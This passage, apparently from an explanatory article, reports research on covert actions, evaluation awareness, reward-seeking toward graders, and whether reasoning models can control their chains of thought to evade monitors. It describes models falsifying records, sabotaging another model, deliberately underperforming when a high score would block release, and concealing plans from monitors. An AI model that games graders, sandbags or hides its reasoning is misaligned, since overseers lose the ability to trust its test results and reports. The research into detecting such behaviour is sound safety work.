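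Recognising the tests probably didn't cause most of the improvement. Stated recognition rose by about 3 percentage points, while o3's covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if every additional case of recognition had turned a covert action into an honest one, that would explain only a quarter of the fall. But this calculation leaves out tests that a model recognised without saying so, and nobody knows how many there were.

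The training had a smaller effect in a more realistic test, cutting deception from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations representative of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller improvement if some of the honesty depended on noticing a test.

Two further experiments are more encouraging. In one, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 in imaginary scenarios. After the training against covert actions, o4-mini attempted sabotage much less often. When it did, it tended to be open about it, and sometimes emailed people to tell them. This resembles replacement and revelation, but in the model's actions.

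In the other experiment, the researchers took a model trained for honesty and trained it further on coding, using over 100 times as much computing power as the honesty training had. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate before the honesty training. This was a partial removal test because the model was no longer rewarded for honesty. But the researchers measured its honesty with the same evaluations, which it could still have recognised.

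### What a model believes its grader wants

Ordinary training can increase models' stated recognition of alignment tests much more than the honesty training did. In one OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn said that the rate was 54% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that he could no longer trust that model's test results.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They looked more broadly, for any reasoning about rewards or oversight that lay outside the scenario a model had been given. One of their tests pushes a model to falsify records that show a value over the permitted limit. Late in the capabilities training, the model reasoned about oversight or rewards in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%.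 In the released version of o3, which had also had safety training, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%.

The released model may have behaved better for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader while still trying to please it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. In a test where a high score would supposedly stop the model's release, however, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of attempts, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

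Newer figures are just as hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, mentioned recognising an alignment test in 16% of attempts, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and mention them less often.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to study this without relying on what a model writes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims. For one copy, the grader rewards a certain way of writing code and the user prefers the alternative. For the other copy, it is the reverse. They then calculated

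grader gap = use of the style when the grader rewards it − use of the style when the grader rewards the alternative

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both the grader and the user would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the user would have a negative gap. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. It was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

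They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. What a copy had learned made little difference to whether an early version kept its promise, but it made a large difference for a late version, much as the fundraisers' honesty depended on the checks they could observe.

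A model like this could pass every honesty test as long as it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The experiment doesn't show how much of the tendency remained in the version of o3 that OpenAI released. But it is a better check than counting how often a model mentions a grader, because a model that stops writing about its grader can still have a large gap.

### How well models can control their reasoning

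A model that knows about its monitor can evade it only if it can control what it writes while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested this on 13 models in early 2026. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of attempts, and often kept failing even after noticing that they were.

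Larger models did somewhat better, though the advantage levelled off. Models did worse when they reasoned for longer, and one model's success rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. Telling models about a monitor improved their control only slightly.

Longer reasoning lowers the success rate partly because each sentence is another chance to make a mistake. If a model has a 95% chance of following the instruction in each sentence, it has a 60% chance of getting through 10 sentences without a mistake but only an 8% chance of getting through 50. When Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly, its success rate rose from 3.2% to 9.1%, but only to 6.1% after they corrected for length. With this correction, their training for openness made no meaningful difference, which is reassuring because a model with better control of its reasoning could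 also use that control to hide things.

Models that are better at following instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it in lowercase, also seem to be better at concealing a plan. Among the eight models that Haskins and colleagues studied, those that followed such instructions more reliably also tended to become harder to catch after reading about the monitor, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.90 for instructions that required a model to change how it reasoned and not just its use of capital letters. Eight models is a small sample, and more capable models may be better at both.

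The low success rates later rose. Forkast reports rates of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in a system card in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* confirms that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol, includes incriminating information less often and is harder to monitor.

Better control is only one possible reason. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, so a monitor may have less to read even if the model hides nothing. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

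OpenAI now runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for customers, as it already did inside the company. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified that the lack of observed failures in the model's alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. It added that readers should weigh the results alongside the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.
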